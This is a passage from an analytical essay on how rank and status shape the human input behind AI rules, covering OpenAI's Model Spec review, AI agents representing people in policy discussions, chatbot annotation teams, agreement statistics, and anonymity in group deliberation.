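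The proposals then went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned products and risks that the survey could not capture. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also states that changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions were less likely to succeed. The company was exercising formal authority. Participants were not deferring to it, because the decision was never theirs to give up. This veto matters more for the final text than any difference in speaking time, because even participants with exactly equal influence on the survey result could change the rules only as far as the company allowed.

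A veto may be justified, because someone ranking replies one at a time has little reason to consider what happens if a million people use the same permissive rule to produce political propaganda. But the review brings back the conditions that the survey was designed to avoid. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can comment on the document or propose changes, and that a broad set of people from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed text, and the company reports that "real consensus is often possible".

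These colleagues know one another's job titles and share responsibility for a joint decision, so they fit status characteristics theory considerably better than strangers filling in a survey do. A junior employee's objection might succeed on its merits or be dropped after even slight disapproval from a director, and either way the published text would look like consensus. OpenAI could look for this effect by recording who proposed each change, their grade, and what became of the proposal. A large gap in acceptance rates between senior and junior staff would not prove bias, since senior staff may make better proposals, but it would be a reason to have reviewers judge a sample without names.

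### Agents that stand in for people

More recently, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposed that an AI agent interview each person about a policy and then represent that person in a discussion with other people's agents. The agents write under aliases and send one message per round, while another AI drafts the policy. In principle, this hides faces, accents and job titles, and gives each agent the same number of turns. Because the agents also do the writing, a bus driver's case can be as well written as a surgeon's.

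Anthis and colleagues first tested the system on simulated people with life stories written by a language model. In 1,000 discussions about governing large teams of AI agents, the simulated people accepted the draft so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real panels rarely accept a draft this readily, so such simulations would be a poor way to study who defers to whom.

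The researchers then made conflict unavoidable by having the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. They scored how close the final budget came to each person's own:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum over the four priorities of |person's share − group's share|)

Suppose a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which total 40, so the similarity is 80. As with Drisdelle's leadership score, a person can be close to the result by luck. But Anthis and colleagues assigned the agents' instructions at random, so luck should even out across 5,947 discussions, and the remaining differences reflect the effects of the instructions.

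Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers, and when they spoke later in the round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 brought the budget closer to their person's wishes than agents running on any of the other four models tested, and those on Mistral Large did worst. Whether an agent argued through personal stories or structured logic made no detectable difference, so the agents apparently did not discount stories in the way Young and Sanders feared human listeners would.

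Agents therefore remove some advantages and create others. Someone who knows how to instruct an AI would gain influence over the outcome, whereas the student on the video call gained only the group's respect. If people had to bring their own agents, anyone able to pay for a more persuasive model would gain influence too. The organiser could supply identical agents with fixed message lengths, but would then be deciding how forcefully each person may argue.

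In a further experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated taking part in the discussion themselves 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy 6.1. They saw the first two as about equally fair. The other participants in the discussion were all AI agents, so the study did not test whether agents would protect a lower-status person from a higher-status one. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare sending an agent with talking to other humans, they were evenly split.

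Some participants thought their agents had been too polite, and one felt that theirs "was steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented than the average participant. In a real process, many people would presumably ask for a stubborn agent, and anyone who left theirs on its polite default could lose influence without knowing it. An agent can also raise the caretaker's point about the clinic being shut at night, but the caretaker will not hear the surgeon's answer. People who sent an agent changed their own budgets slightly less than when they joined the discussion themselves, by 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4.

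## Teams that label and rate AI outputs

People who rate chatbot answers for a living face pressures that participants in a public forum don't. They have a client, a manager and a deadline, and two raters may have to agree on one label before either can move on. A fairly typical workflow has six steps, and rank can influence each one.

| Step | What happens | Where rank enters |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The client defines the labels | Annotators apply the definitions but can seldom change them |
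| Training | A trainer or experienced annotator goes through examples with newcomers | Newcomers learn the trainer's reading along with the rules |
| First labels | Annotators rate items alone | They may guess what a reviewer or client wants |
| Discussion | Annotators who disagree explain their labels and may change them | The junior one may give way |
| Adjudication | A reviewer or senior annotator settles what remains | The senior person's view becomes the label |
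| Quality scores | Managers compare each annotator with the others | People who often dissent may lose pay or work |

The client's power over the guidelines and the adjudicator's power over the label are official, so a developer can find out who used them. Influence during training and discussion is harder to trace because the final label doesn't record it.

### A chain of command

The best early account of rank in this work is *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020). It draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies in 2019, before this work was mainly about chatbots. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, at $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per image. The researchers also interviewed managers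 at larger annotation companies and engineers at a firm that buys labelled images, for 24 interviews in all.

Annotators at both companies mostly took their doubts to a superior instead of discussing them with each other. In Buenos Aires, a question went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. In Sofia, when several annotators labelled things inconsistently, managers called them to "alignment meetings" to standardise their understanding.

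On one project in Buenos Aires, a possible client wanted the team to count vehicles in video from a petrol station but gave no instructions, leaving the team to devise the categories. Annotators suggested adding pick-ups and SUVs, and the team leader and quality analyst approved. But the analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most," and several people worried about not knowing what the client expected. Annotators can defer to a client who isn't in the room, so having them work alone does not prevent this kind of influence.

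The Sofia team sorted people in photographs by sex, age and "ethnicity" for a client building facial recognition. The seven options for ethnicity included "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". Annotators told the researchers that this was easy, and the project manager could not remember anyone asking a question. Annotators on such a team could agree very often without anyone examining whether the categories made sense. The founder said that when in doubt, the company usually obeyed the client.

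Obeying a client is often reasonable. Someone building an insurance app knows better than an annotator which scratches the app needs to detect, and many annotators preferred clear instructions because vague ones slowed them down. Obeying may also not be deference in the strict sense if the annotator never formed a different view. The interviews are weak evidence of whether annotators held different views, because most of those in Sofia spoke limited English and gave simplified answers, and the founder had proposed whom to interview. Some may have had objections that they could not or did not want to express. Miceli and her co-authors also chose companies with traditional management because they expected hierarchy to be easier to see there than on a crowdwork platform.

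### Settling disputes about chatbot answers

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a more recent investigation into people who rate Google's Gemini chatbot for a contractor, GlobalLogic. The journalist Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former workers. One described comparing two answers to a prompt and choosing the one that better fitted the guidelines. Other raters then judged the same case, and those who disagreed held a "consensus meeting". In practice, the worker said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

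This is one anonymous worker's account, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It also describes intimidation, not respect for the other rater's ability. Casilli, a sociologist Bansal interviewed, offers an explanation closer to status: people with more "cultural capital" (roughly, the education and manners that carry prestige) or more motivation may sway the group. Both explanations could be true, since an educated rater may find it easier to be domineering.

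Working conditions at the contractor probably make raters more willing to yield. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, so time spent defending one rating leaves less for the next. Google also told contractors in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise, though they could flag what they didn't know. If two raters disagree about an astrophysics answer that neither understands, they have little to go on except how confident each of them seems.

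Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a bullied rater would distort the measurements rather than the training. Distorted measurements could still affect the chatbot if managers use them to decide which version to release.

Rank can also differ among annotators who do the same job. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose developers collected rankings and 1-to-5 ratings of answers. About 40 per cent of the annotators were the project's own researchers and specialists, and the rest were outside contractors. *PLLuM* says careful recruitment and training laid the foundation for high agreement, but the contractors may instead have learned to rate as the staff did. The developers could check by comparing the two groups' ratings from before and after training. If both groups'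 ratings changed, they probably learned from each other or from the guidelines, but if only the contractors' ratings changed, the staff's judgment had become the standard. That might be fine for grammar, but less so for fairness, which the annotators also rated.

Abualhaija, Aydemir and colleagues concluded in *Replication in Requirements Engineering* (2023), based on their own experience of labelling software specifications, that annotation protocols and training typically leave out persuasion, authority and peer pressure, including whether a team should seek consensus, take a majority vote or let the senior person decide. In one of their projects, two annotators independently labelled more than 1,500 requirements and then met to discuss their differences, with a third person available if neither could convince the other. They resolved every disagreement. Good arguments could explain this,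 but so could fatigue, which the researchers list among the problems of annotation.

### How agreement can triple without new information

Suppose a senior annotator and two juniors are deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The senior says "harmful". Each junior privately agrees with probability 0.4, independently of the other. "Harmful" wins a majority if at least one junior agrees, and the label is unanimous if both do:

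majority: 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

unanimous: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Now let the three talk, and suppose that a junior who disagrees gives way half the time, purely because of the senior's rank. Each junior's chance of ending up at "harmful" rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which gives:

majority: 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

unanimous: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

After the discussion, the team is unanimous three times as often, although nobody has learned anything about the answer. Before the discussion, the juniors would have outvoted the senior on 36 of every 100 such answers. Now they do so on only 9, so 27 labels have changed because of rank alone.

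The effect can be larger if a team discards the cases on which people still disagree. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots that remember a user's preferences know when to apply them, had three annotators judge each case and kept only the unanimous ones. This removes borderline cases, such as an unusual layout that one person finds readable and another finds too informal. But if the three annotators in the example worked under the same rule, yielding to the senior would raise the number of cases kept from 16 in 100 to 49, all with the senior's label, and the finished dataset would show perfect agreement.

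Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that allows for luck. The commonest for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't), three people judged whether each of 299 items contained inappropriate agreement. Two of them flagged 46 and 43 per cent of the items, so they would have agreed on about half by chance. They agreed on 97 per cent, which gives a kappa of (0.970 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.94. The other two pairs scored 0.81 and 0.86.

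These scores are high, but the annotators had already discussed the items on which they conflicted. The study therefore reports the scores as agreement between final labels, not as a measure of how reliably people would judge the items independently. Annotators who still disagreed after the discussion could keep their own labels, which puts less pressure on dissenters than requiring a single answer. Still, we could only tell how much of the agreement came from the discussion by running the same calculation on the labels from before it.

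Kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by labelling at random in their usual proportions. It does not correct for deference, so a junior labeller who copies a senior one can still raise the score.

A team sometimes needs to know where its annotators disagree. In a second project, Abualhaija and colleagues looked for ambiguous pronouns in 200 software requirements. They counted a pronoun as ambiguous if two annotators read it differently or if either one marked it as unclear, and they found 103 ambiguous requirements. If the annotators had first talked until they agreed on a reading, many of these requirements would presumably have looked clear, and a programmer might later have read them differently.

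### What changed when annotators talked

Some evidence supports the claim that discussion improves agreement. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), two small groups labelled 11,973 online comments for qualities that help or hinder understanding across social divides, such as curiosity and moral outrage. The annotators discussed definitions and examples during three training sessions, then met a researcher every week to go over difficult cases. The table compares their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with that of crowdworkers who had labelled similar data without any such contact. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

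| Quality | Crowdworkers | Annotators who met |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The average gain is 0.25, which is large. But the researchers did not assign annotators to the two methods at random, and much else differed. They interviewed the second set of annotators before hiring them, looking for people who could explain their reasoning. None of those annotators described themselves as politically centrist or right of centre, so they may have agreed about moral outrage partly because they were outraged by the same things. Clearer definitions also improve agreement, even without discussion. In pilot studies with crowdworkers, agreement across the qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 before the researchers rewrote the definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 afterwards.

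The annotators' comments could reflect learning or conformity. One said that hearing colleagues' approaches "helped me refine my own", and another described working to get back to labels that were "consistent with the team as a whole". Schmer-Galunder and colleagues state that alpha measures how well an annotator aligns with the others, not how good the labels are.

For a smaller study in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) had six annotators label social media posts for hostility to autistic people. One was an expert in detecting hate speech and the others were graduate students. After each round, they discussed the posts they had disagreed on. Agreement rose from −0.3, which is worse than chance, to 0.2 in the second round and eventually to a moderate level.

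The rise does not show what effect the discussions had, because the labels, the definitions and the posts also changed between rounds. The annotators also chose different labels when they worked together. Working alone, half of them had marked certain posts "ableist but not anti-autistic", meaning hostile to disabled people but not to autistic people in particular. When they labelled together, they called the same posts "explicitly anti-autistic". In a group, they also felt less confident calling a post "not ableist" and tended to choose "unrelated" instead.

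This could reflect pressure to say what the group seems to approve of, rather than rank. Any colleague might think a person insensitive for saying aloud that a post is harmless, and calling it "unrelated" avoids having to judge. The result for a developer could be much the same, since a model using the group's labels would be trained on fewer posts about autism that people had judged acceptable. Rizvi warns that automated moderation can already censor autistic people who use reclaimed words among themselves.

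Discussion can also uncover a fault in the labels that neither annotator could have fixed alone. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) worked with local fact-checkers in four countries, two of them in Kenya. The fact-checkers recorded what kind of group each hostile post targeted. A second annotator then labelled the post without seeing the first label, so neither could defer to the other at that stage. The two Kenyans disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin were ethnic minorities. One counted them as minorities because most other ethnic groups are pitted against them. The other objected that they are the country's two most populous groups and are well represented in positions of power.

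The two annotators agreed on a new label, "large ethnic group", and the researchers sent back every post that the change might affect, including those on which the two had already agreed. The new label does not call these groups minorities, but the dataset still lists them as protected, so attacks on them count as more serious than attacks on politicians or the state. A senior adjudicator choosing between "minority" and "not a minority" would have settled the dispute faster but rejected one annotator's point. Both men were fact-checkers, so occupation gave neither an obvious advantage, though ethnicity might have given one of them more standing on this question.

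### The price of dissent

An annotator who holds out against a colleague may be penalised later, because many teams treat agreement as a measure of good work. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces this habit to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced or careless. Someone from the community that a post attacks may recognise an insult that everyone else misses, in which case the average is wrong.

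How well raters agree with each other can affect their pay and whether they keep their jobs. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues raised one group's hourly rate from $15 to $18 because its members worked fast and agreed well. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how language models judge answers, a separate team managed 46 contractors and could remove anyone who failed attention checks or agreed too little with the others. The team removed one further person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4 to 72.3 per cent.

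The exclusion therefore hardly mattered in that study, but the threat of exclusion could matter more, because it can change labels without anyone being removed. In the three-annotator example, a junior who never yields disagrees with the senior 60 per cent of the time, while one who yields half the time disagrees only 30 per cent. A manager who ranks annotators by agreement with the senior would therefore prefer the second junior, even though both juniors have the same opinions and the second reports them less faithfully.

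Managers need a way to catch people who click at random. Fleisig and colleagues mention several that don't depend on agreement about hard cases, including control items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree, and checks that an annotator's related labels are consistent. Completion time is another, though it may penalise slow and careful people. With such checks, a developer could keep each annotator's separate label in the data without keeping the spam.

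### Clarifying or giving way?

Annotators can still benefit from discussing their answers. A colleague can quickly correct someone who missed the word "not", misunderstood a medical term or applied last month's guidelines. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which pairs of crowdworkers with different answers argue over several turns. They can quote the training rules, answer each other's specific claims and point out what the other overlooked, which made them more likely to reach correct answers. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, likewise found that discussion can increase accuracy. In their study of one objective and one subjective task, whether people could resolve a case depended partly on why they had disagreed and on how much and how well they discussed it.

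Accuracy gains are good evidence that people learned something, because simply deferring to a colleague improves accuracy only if that colleague is more often right. But accuracy can be measured only when there is a correct answer. Crowdworkers are also usually strangers with no power over each other's next contract, so the benefits may be smaller in a team where one person reports to the other.

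*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) suggests first separating ambiguity from disagreement. An item is ambiguous if individual annotators are unsure about it, and disputed if they are confident in different answers. Chen and Zhang tested this on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic online comments are. For ambiguous items, they added context, such as what a comment was replying to. For disputed items, they recruited a new group to discuss the item and turned the discussion into written guidelines. Among the most disputed tenth of items, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22 per cent for word pairs and 11 per cent for toxic comments. Applying the remedies to all items worked less well, and adding context to all items slightly increased disagreement, apparently because people who see more of a conversation find more to disagree about.

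Written guidelines can also help a team tell whether junior annotators changed their labels because a senior clarified the issue or because they yielded to the senior. Suppose the senior in the three-annotator example says that the chatbot's answer is harmful because it leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. The team could write that reason down without a name and give it to new junior annotators who have never met the senior. If 70 per cent of them say "harmful", the reason accounts for the whole rise from 40 per cent. If the figure stays at 40, the original juniors were probably yielding, and a figure of 55 would suggest both clarification and yielding. The team should also have new annotators rate some disputed items without any note, because items chosen for extreme disagreement tend to show less of it when rated again.

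A team could run an easier check by recording each person's rank, their private label and confidence before the discussion, and their private label afterwards. If juniors change their labels far more often than seniors, this may only be because seniors are right more often. Control items on which the senior starts out wrong can help separate this explanation from deference. On those items, the senior should switch to the right label if discussion corrects misreadings, whereas the junior would switch to the wrong one if juniors defer. The confidence records would help show whether people follow rank or whoever sounds surest.

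Control items cannot settle questions of value, and even the unsigned note has a weakness on such questions, because new annotators may follow a written rule on the assumption that the client wants it. A team can find out by asking annotators separately what the guidelines require and whether they think the guidelines are right. Bansal reports that in April 2025 GlobalLogic's raters received new guidelines, under which a model that repeated a user's hate speech was not committing a safety violation as long as it had not generated the material itself. (Google said its hate speech policies had not changed.) Raters could all agree that the rule allowed an answer while most of them thought the rule was wrong, and a single column of labels would record only their agreement.

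## Hiding who is speaking

New annotators who read a senior colleague's reason on an unsigned note can weigh the reason but can't defer to the person. Organisers can also hide members' identities throughout a discussion, so that members have no status cues from which to guess who is more competent. If a bus driver in a group of six doesn't know that another member is a surgeon, the surgeon's job can't make the driver give way. *Reducing Social Context Cues* (Sproull and Kiesler, 1986) explored this idea in a study of email at a large American company.

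The driver still knows their own job, though, and may expect to be less useful than whoever is behind the other messages. Suppose the surgeon and the driver each assume that an unseen partner is average, with an expectation value of 0. With the laboratory averages for m and q, their chances of keeping an initial answer when the partner disagrees are:

surgeon: 0.63 + 0.10 × 0.18 ≈ 0.65

driver: 0.63 − 0.10 × 0.18 ≈ 0.61

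When each person knows the other's job, the figures are 0.67 and 0.59, so hiding the jobs halves the gap. Hiding them might even remove it, because people who can't see that their jobs differ may not think about jobs.

### From text chat to the Delphi method

Organisers can hide more or less, depending on the format:

| Format | What it hides | What members can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat under real names | Faces, voices and accents | Names, writing style, typing speed and who replied first |
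| Text chat under pseudonyms | Names as well | Writing style, speed and everything a pseudonym has said so far |
| Written contributions collected separately | Speed and order as well | Spelling, vocabulary and length |
| Delphi method | Often the original wording as well | A summary of reasons, and how far their own answer is from the group's |

If participants keep the same pseudonym throughout a discussion, a new ranking can form. If "Heron" makes three good points in the first ten minutes, the others will probably take Heron's fourth point more seriously, whoever Heron is. A new pseudonym for each message would prevent this but make the argument hard to follow. If organisers instead collect contributions separately, everyone writes before reading anyone else, so no opening remark influences what the others write.

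Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to gather experts' estimates without a meeting. A coordinator sends the experts a question, and they answer privately with their reasons. The coordinator then circulates the middle answer, the spread and the reasons, without names. The experts reconsider and answer again, usually for a few rounds or until the answers stop changing.

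On the medical-advice question, the six people's opening marks were 1, 5, 7, 7, 8 and 8, so the coordinator would report a median of 7. If everyone then moved halfway to the median without reading any reasons, the marks would become 4, 6, 7, 7, 7.5 and 7.5. The range would halve and the average would rise from 6 to 6.5, even though nobody had learned anything new about medicine. The surgeon would move furthest, from 1 to 4. Delphi removes the advantage of the surgeon's title, but it can put pressure on anyone with an unusual view, and next time that might be the carer. The coordinator could reduce the pressure by circulating the reasons without the median.

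Anonymity may even strengthen pressure from the group as a whole. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) steered groups towards valuing either efficiency or helping others. Anonymous groups then solved their task in line with that value, while identifiable groups did not. The explanation is that people who can't see each other as individuals pay more attention to what "we" in the group supposedly want. On a public panel, whoever writes the welcome message, usually someone working for the organiser, is best placed to suggest what "we" want.

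### What the email experiments compared

*The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) provides the best-known evidence on text communication. Each group had one high-status member, a graduate student, and three low-status members, who were undergraduates. The same groups made comparable decisions face to face and by email. Face to face, the graduate student dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a particular answer. First advocates had more influence than later ones. By email, participation and influence were more equal, and undergraduates also went first. In other experiments, reviewed in *Social Impacts of Electronic Mail in Organizations* (Garton and Wellman, 1993), three-person groups had half as much inequality in participation by email as in conversation.

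The members of the 1991 groups knew who the graduate student was, so this result didn't come from hiding status. Email let all four people type at the same time instead of taking turns, so an undergraduate could propose an answer before reading the graduate's. An organiser who wants this benefit may not need anonymity. Asking everyone on a video call to write down a proposal before anyone speaks might work as well.

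The face-to-face inequality was also pronounced only when the high-status member's expertise was relevant to the decision. Email may therefore have removed some sensible attention to someone who knew more. Garton and Wellman describe email as an "undiscriminating 'muffler'" of differences in expertise as well as in status. On the six-person panel, email might weaken the surgeon's warning about a drug combination as much as the surgeon's opinion on how much risk an adult may take.

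Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1995), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information*, ran three experiments on mixed-status groups and found that status differences persisted both face to face and by computer. They suggest that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, matter more than the medium. In the earlier experiment, the high-status member was always alone against three others, so being outnumbered might have offset the advantage of rank. When Weisband and colleagues separated rank from being in a minority, the effect of status on decisions grew, according to Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008) in *Interpersonal Sensitivity in Computer-Mediated and Face-to-Face Conversations*.

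In one of the three experiments, participants knew that their group contained two graduate students and one undergraduate, but not who was who. The undergraduate could infer that both of the others were graduate students, while each graduate student knew only that one of the other two was. Announcing who is in a group while hiding the names, as in "You'll be chatting with five clinicians and a patient", can therefore leave the lowest-status member knowing the most about who ranks where.

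Boucher and colleagues call the wider evidence "decidedly mixed". In one study they describe, doctors contributed more often than nurses and administrators to a computer discussion, as one would expect in a meeting. *Equality of participation and influence in groups* followed 30 face-to-face and 30 text-chat groups for seven weeks and found that text chat did not simply make groups more equal, since the results also depended on the mix of men and women. When participants know each other's names, text discussion seems to equalise participation fairly often and influence less reliably.

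Questions of value may need more protection from status effects than questions of fact. In *Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication*, Tan, Wei and colleagues ran matching experiments in Singapore and the United States and found that status had more influence in groups deciding on a preference than in groups solving a problem with a right answer. This counts against the stricter version of status characteristics theory, which excludes such preferences. Status may matter more in these decisions because a group with no right answer to check has less basis for challenging a confident high-status member.

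Removing names can also backfire. Postmes and Spears (2002) found that bringing gender stereotypes to mind changed how people behaved only when they were anonymous and had no individual details about one another. Under those conditions, men dominated discussion of a masculine topic but not of a feminine one. Members who know nothing about each other still have beliefs about what men and women are good at, and apply them to themselves. Many people probably think of AI as a masculine topic, so an anonymous panel on chatbots could show the same effect if its briefing brings gender stereotypes to mind.

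### Who wrote in 275 text sessions

In a much larger study of real discussions, *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021) analysed 275 moderated text sessions with 1,609 participants on Common Ground for Action, an American platform for discussing public policy. Participants read a neutral guide to an issue such as immigration or the opioid crisis, and marked which actions they supported and which drawbacks they could accept. The platform showed everyone's choices at once, as totals. Groups of five to 12 then discussed the actions by live chat. An action became part of the group's "common ground" if at least 75 per cent of members supported it and accepted its drawbacks.

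The format has most of the features that should help. Nobody can interrupt, everyone states a private preference before the talk begins, and trained moderators draw people out without adding opinions of their own. Participants still differed in how much they wrote:

| Comparison | Comments | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 8% fewer | No detectable difference |
| Non-white with white participants | 16% fewer | 17% fewer |
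| People over 65 with people under 30 | 15% fewer | 24% fewer |

Women wrote fewer but longer comments than men, so they wrote about as much in total. Kennedy and colleagues think this is probably because nobody could interrupt. But the study had no video or face-to-face groups for comparison, and researchers did not assign people to sessions at random. About three quarters of the participants were under 30, many of them students. Men and women in these groups might have spoken about the same amount in person too.

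The racial gap is harder to explain. It was about the same size for Asian, Latino and Black participants, so trouble with written English is probably not the main cause. It appeared in both student and non-student sessions and did not depend on how many non-white people were in the group. Most participants used their first names, which gave readers a weak cue to race. Non-white participants may also have expected less of their own contributions, and people know their own race whatever the format. Non-white participants were also slightly less satisfied with the common ground, by 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 5, even after Kennedy and colleagues allowed for how much of it each person had supported. The study did not measure whose opinions the common ground followed.

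The result for people over 65 came mainly from sessions outside universities and is based on fewer than a hundred people. Typing speed is an obvious possible explanation. In a live chat, people compete to type quickly instead of competing for the microphone, and the group may have moved on before a slow typist finishes a comment.

The moderator's name also made a difference. When it was recognisably female, men and women posted about equally. The gap seems to have closed because men wrote less, while women wrote about the same amount. Men posted about 12 per cent fewer comments and 8 per cent fewer words than under a moderator with a male name. In the appendix to *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (2019), the narrowing of the gap in comments is statistically significant, but the drop in men's comments falls just short of significance. An organiser who looked only at the gap would see an improvement,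 even though women's share of the discussion had grown without their writing more.

Kennedy and colleagues also report that men were less satisfied when women wrote a larger share of the words. The measure behind this finding is doubtful, because the appendix gives women's average share as 21 per cent, yet women were about 65 per cent of the participants whose gender was known and wrote about as much as men did.

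Sessions whose moderator used a neutral name, such as "CGA", had about 42 per cent fewer comments per person than those with a male-named moderator. Perhaps people are less willing to open up to a moderator without a personal name. But the difference was large among students and small and uncertain among other participants, so it may reflect how some university classes ran the exercise.

### What leaks through

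First names may matter less in text than faces do on video. The appendix describes a test in which 109 students read transcripts of online meetings with members of Congress that included first names, and were then asked whether men or women had been in the majority. Forty-six got it right, 40 got it wrong and 23 couldn't remember. But students who failed to recall the overall mix could still have noticed, while reading, that a particular comment came from "Maria".

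Even without names, spelling, vocabulary, fluency, typing speed and an assured tone can reveal who is writing. In the anonymous chats that *Constructing Gender in Chat Groups* examines, people guessed one another's gender correctly about two thirds of the time. Suppose readers treat each writer entirely according to their guess and are equally accurate about both sexes. The average man is then treated as a man two thirds of the time and as a woman one third of the time, and the reverse is true for the average woman. The difference in how they are treated is a third of what it would be if everyone knew their gender. On these figures, anonymity is well worth having, but it partly replaces a hierarchy of gender with one of writing style, in which a man who writes tentatively would get less attention than before and a woman who writes bluntly would get more.

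Kennedy and colleagues had a computer model guess participants' race, age group and gender from their word use alone. By the counts in the appendix, it classified 70 per cent of people correctly as white or non-white, when always guessing "white" would have been right 56 per cent of the time. It classified 74 per cent correctly as older or younger, compared with 65 per cent for always guessing the larger group, and for gender it barely beat that simple guess. Some of this success had little to do with style, since "Kara" and "Amy" were among the most useful words for guessing age, presumably because people with those names were in particular sessions.

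New hierarchies can also form over text. Boucher and colleagues found that pairs of people settled into dominant and subordinate roles both in person and by text chat, but more sharply by text. Garton and Wellman note that people in organisations add their status to email signatures or copy in someone important. Two annotators who share an office would presumably recognise each other's phrasing under any pseudonym.

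Organisers can hide some of these cues by holding back messages until everyone has written one, so that typing speed doesn't show, and by correcting the spelling in every contribution. Rewriting all the messages in one style, as an AI agent speaking for a member might, would hide more. But if a carer writes "I'm scared it'll tell Dad to double his tablets" and an editor changes it to "risk of incorrect dosage guidance", the edit removes both a clue to her schooling and what might have made her point memorable.

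Anonymity can also make people ruder. Garton and Wellman describe a study of 54 students that counted 34 instances of swearing, insults and name-calling by email and none face to face. Insults could silence the members the format is supposed to protect, so somebody still has to moderate.

### When the speaker is part of the evidence

On some questions, people need to know who is speaking to judge what is said. Suppose a panel is deciding how a chatbot should describe photographs to blind users, and someone writes, "Short descriptions are fine." The comment is evidence if it comes from a blind member who uses such descriptions every day, but a guess if it comes from a sighted member. Likewise, a comment that a chatbot's joke about accents is harmless means something different when it comes from a person who has lost a job over an accent. If the panel treats such comments as unsigned opinions,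 it loses this information, and guesses from the sighted majority will usually outnumber the blind member's comments.

When participants can't see who is speaking, they may also fail to notice who is missing. Kennedy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which online discussions over-represented young, male and white people, yet participants believed the online groups were much more racially and politically diverse than face-to-face ones. Members of a video panel can at least see some absences, for example that nobody on the panel uses a wheelchair.

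One reply is that people can disclose an experience without disclosing their rank. Someone who writes "I've used a screen reader for ten years" shows the panel why the comment deserves attention without revealing whether they are a judge or a cleaner. Organisers could check such claims privately and attach a short label to the comment, which would stop people from making up relevant experience. They could also collect everyone's ratings before and after showing the labels, to see how much the labels affect the ratings.

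Labelling comments with the writer's relevant experience works less well when that experience is itself a status characteristic. Some members expect less of disabled people in general, so someone who mentions a disability may gain authority on screen readers but lose it on other topics. Leaving the disability out avoids that risk, but the panel then loses the evidence. In a group of six, a label such as "cares for a disabled parent" may also identify the writer to anyone who heard the introductions. Comparing ratings from before and after the panel sees a label would show whether the label changed them, but not whether the change was justified.

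Professional experience is the hardest to separate from rank. The surgeon can't write "I see these drug reactions every week" without revealing roughly what they do for a living. Here the organisers could check the claim instead of describing the person. A pharmacist outside the group could confirm that two drugs are dangerous together, and the panel would receive that fact with no title attached. The panel would then read the surgeon's view on how much risk an adult may run as one unsigned comment among six.

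## Changing the group's make-up, rules and expectations

Panel members on a video call and annotators at neighbouring desks can't easily hide who they are from each other. Organisers can still choose who works together and how the group reaches its answer, and they can shape what members believe the task requires.

### Ninety-four groups and two voting rules

The fullest test of make-up and voting rules is Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker's *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). They divided 470 people into 94 groups of five, randomly assigned the number of women in each group, from none to five, and rolled dice to decide whether the group would decide by majority or unanimous vote. The participants were students and residents of two American communities, one liberal and one conservative. All were white and non-Hispanic, because varying race as well would have required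 many more groups.

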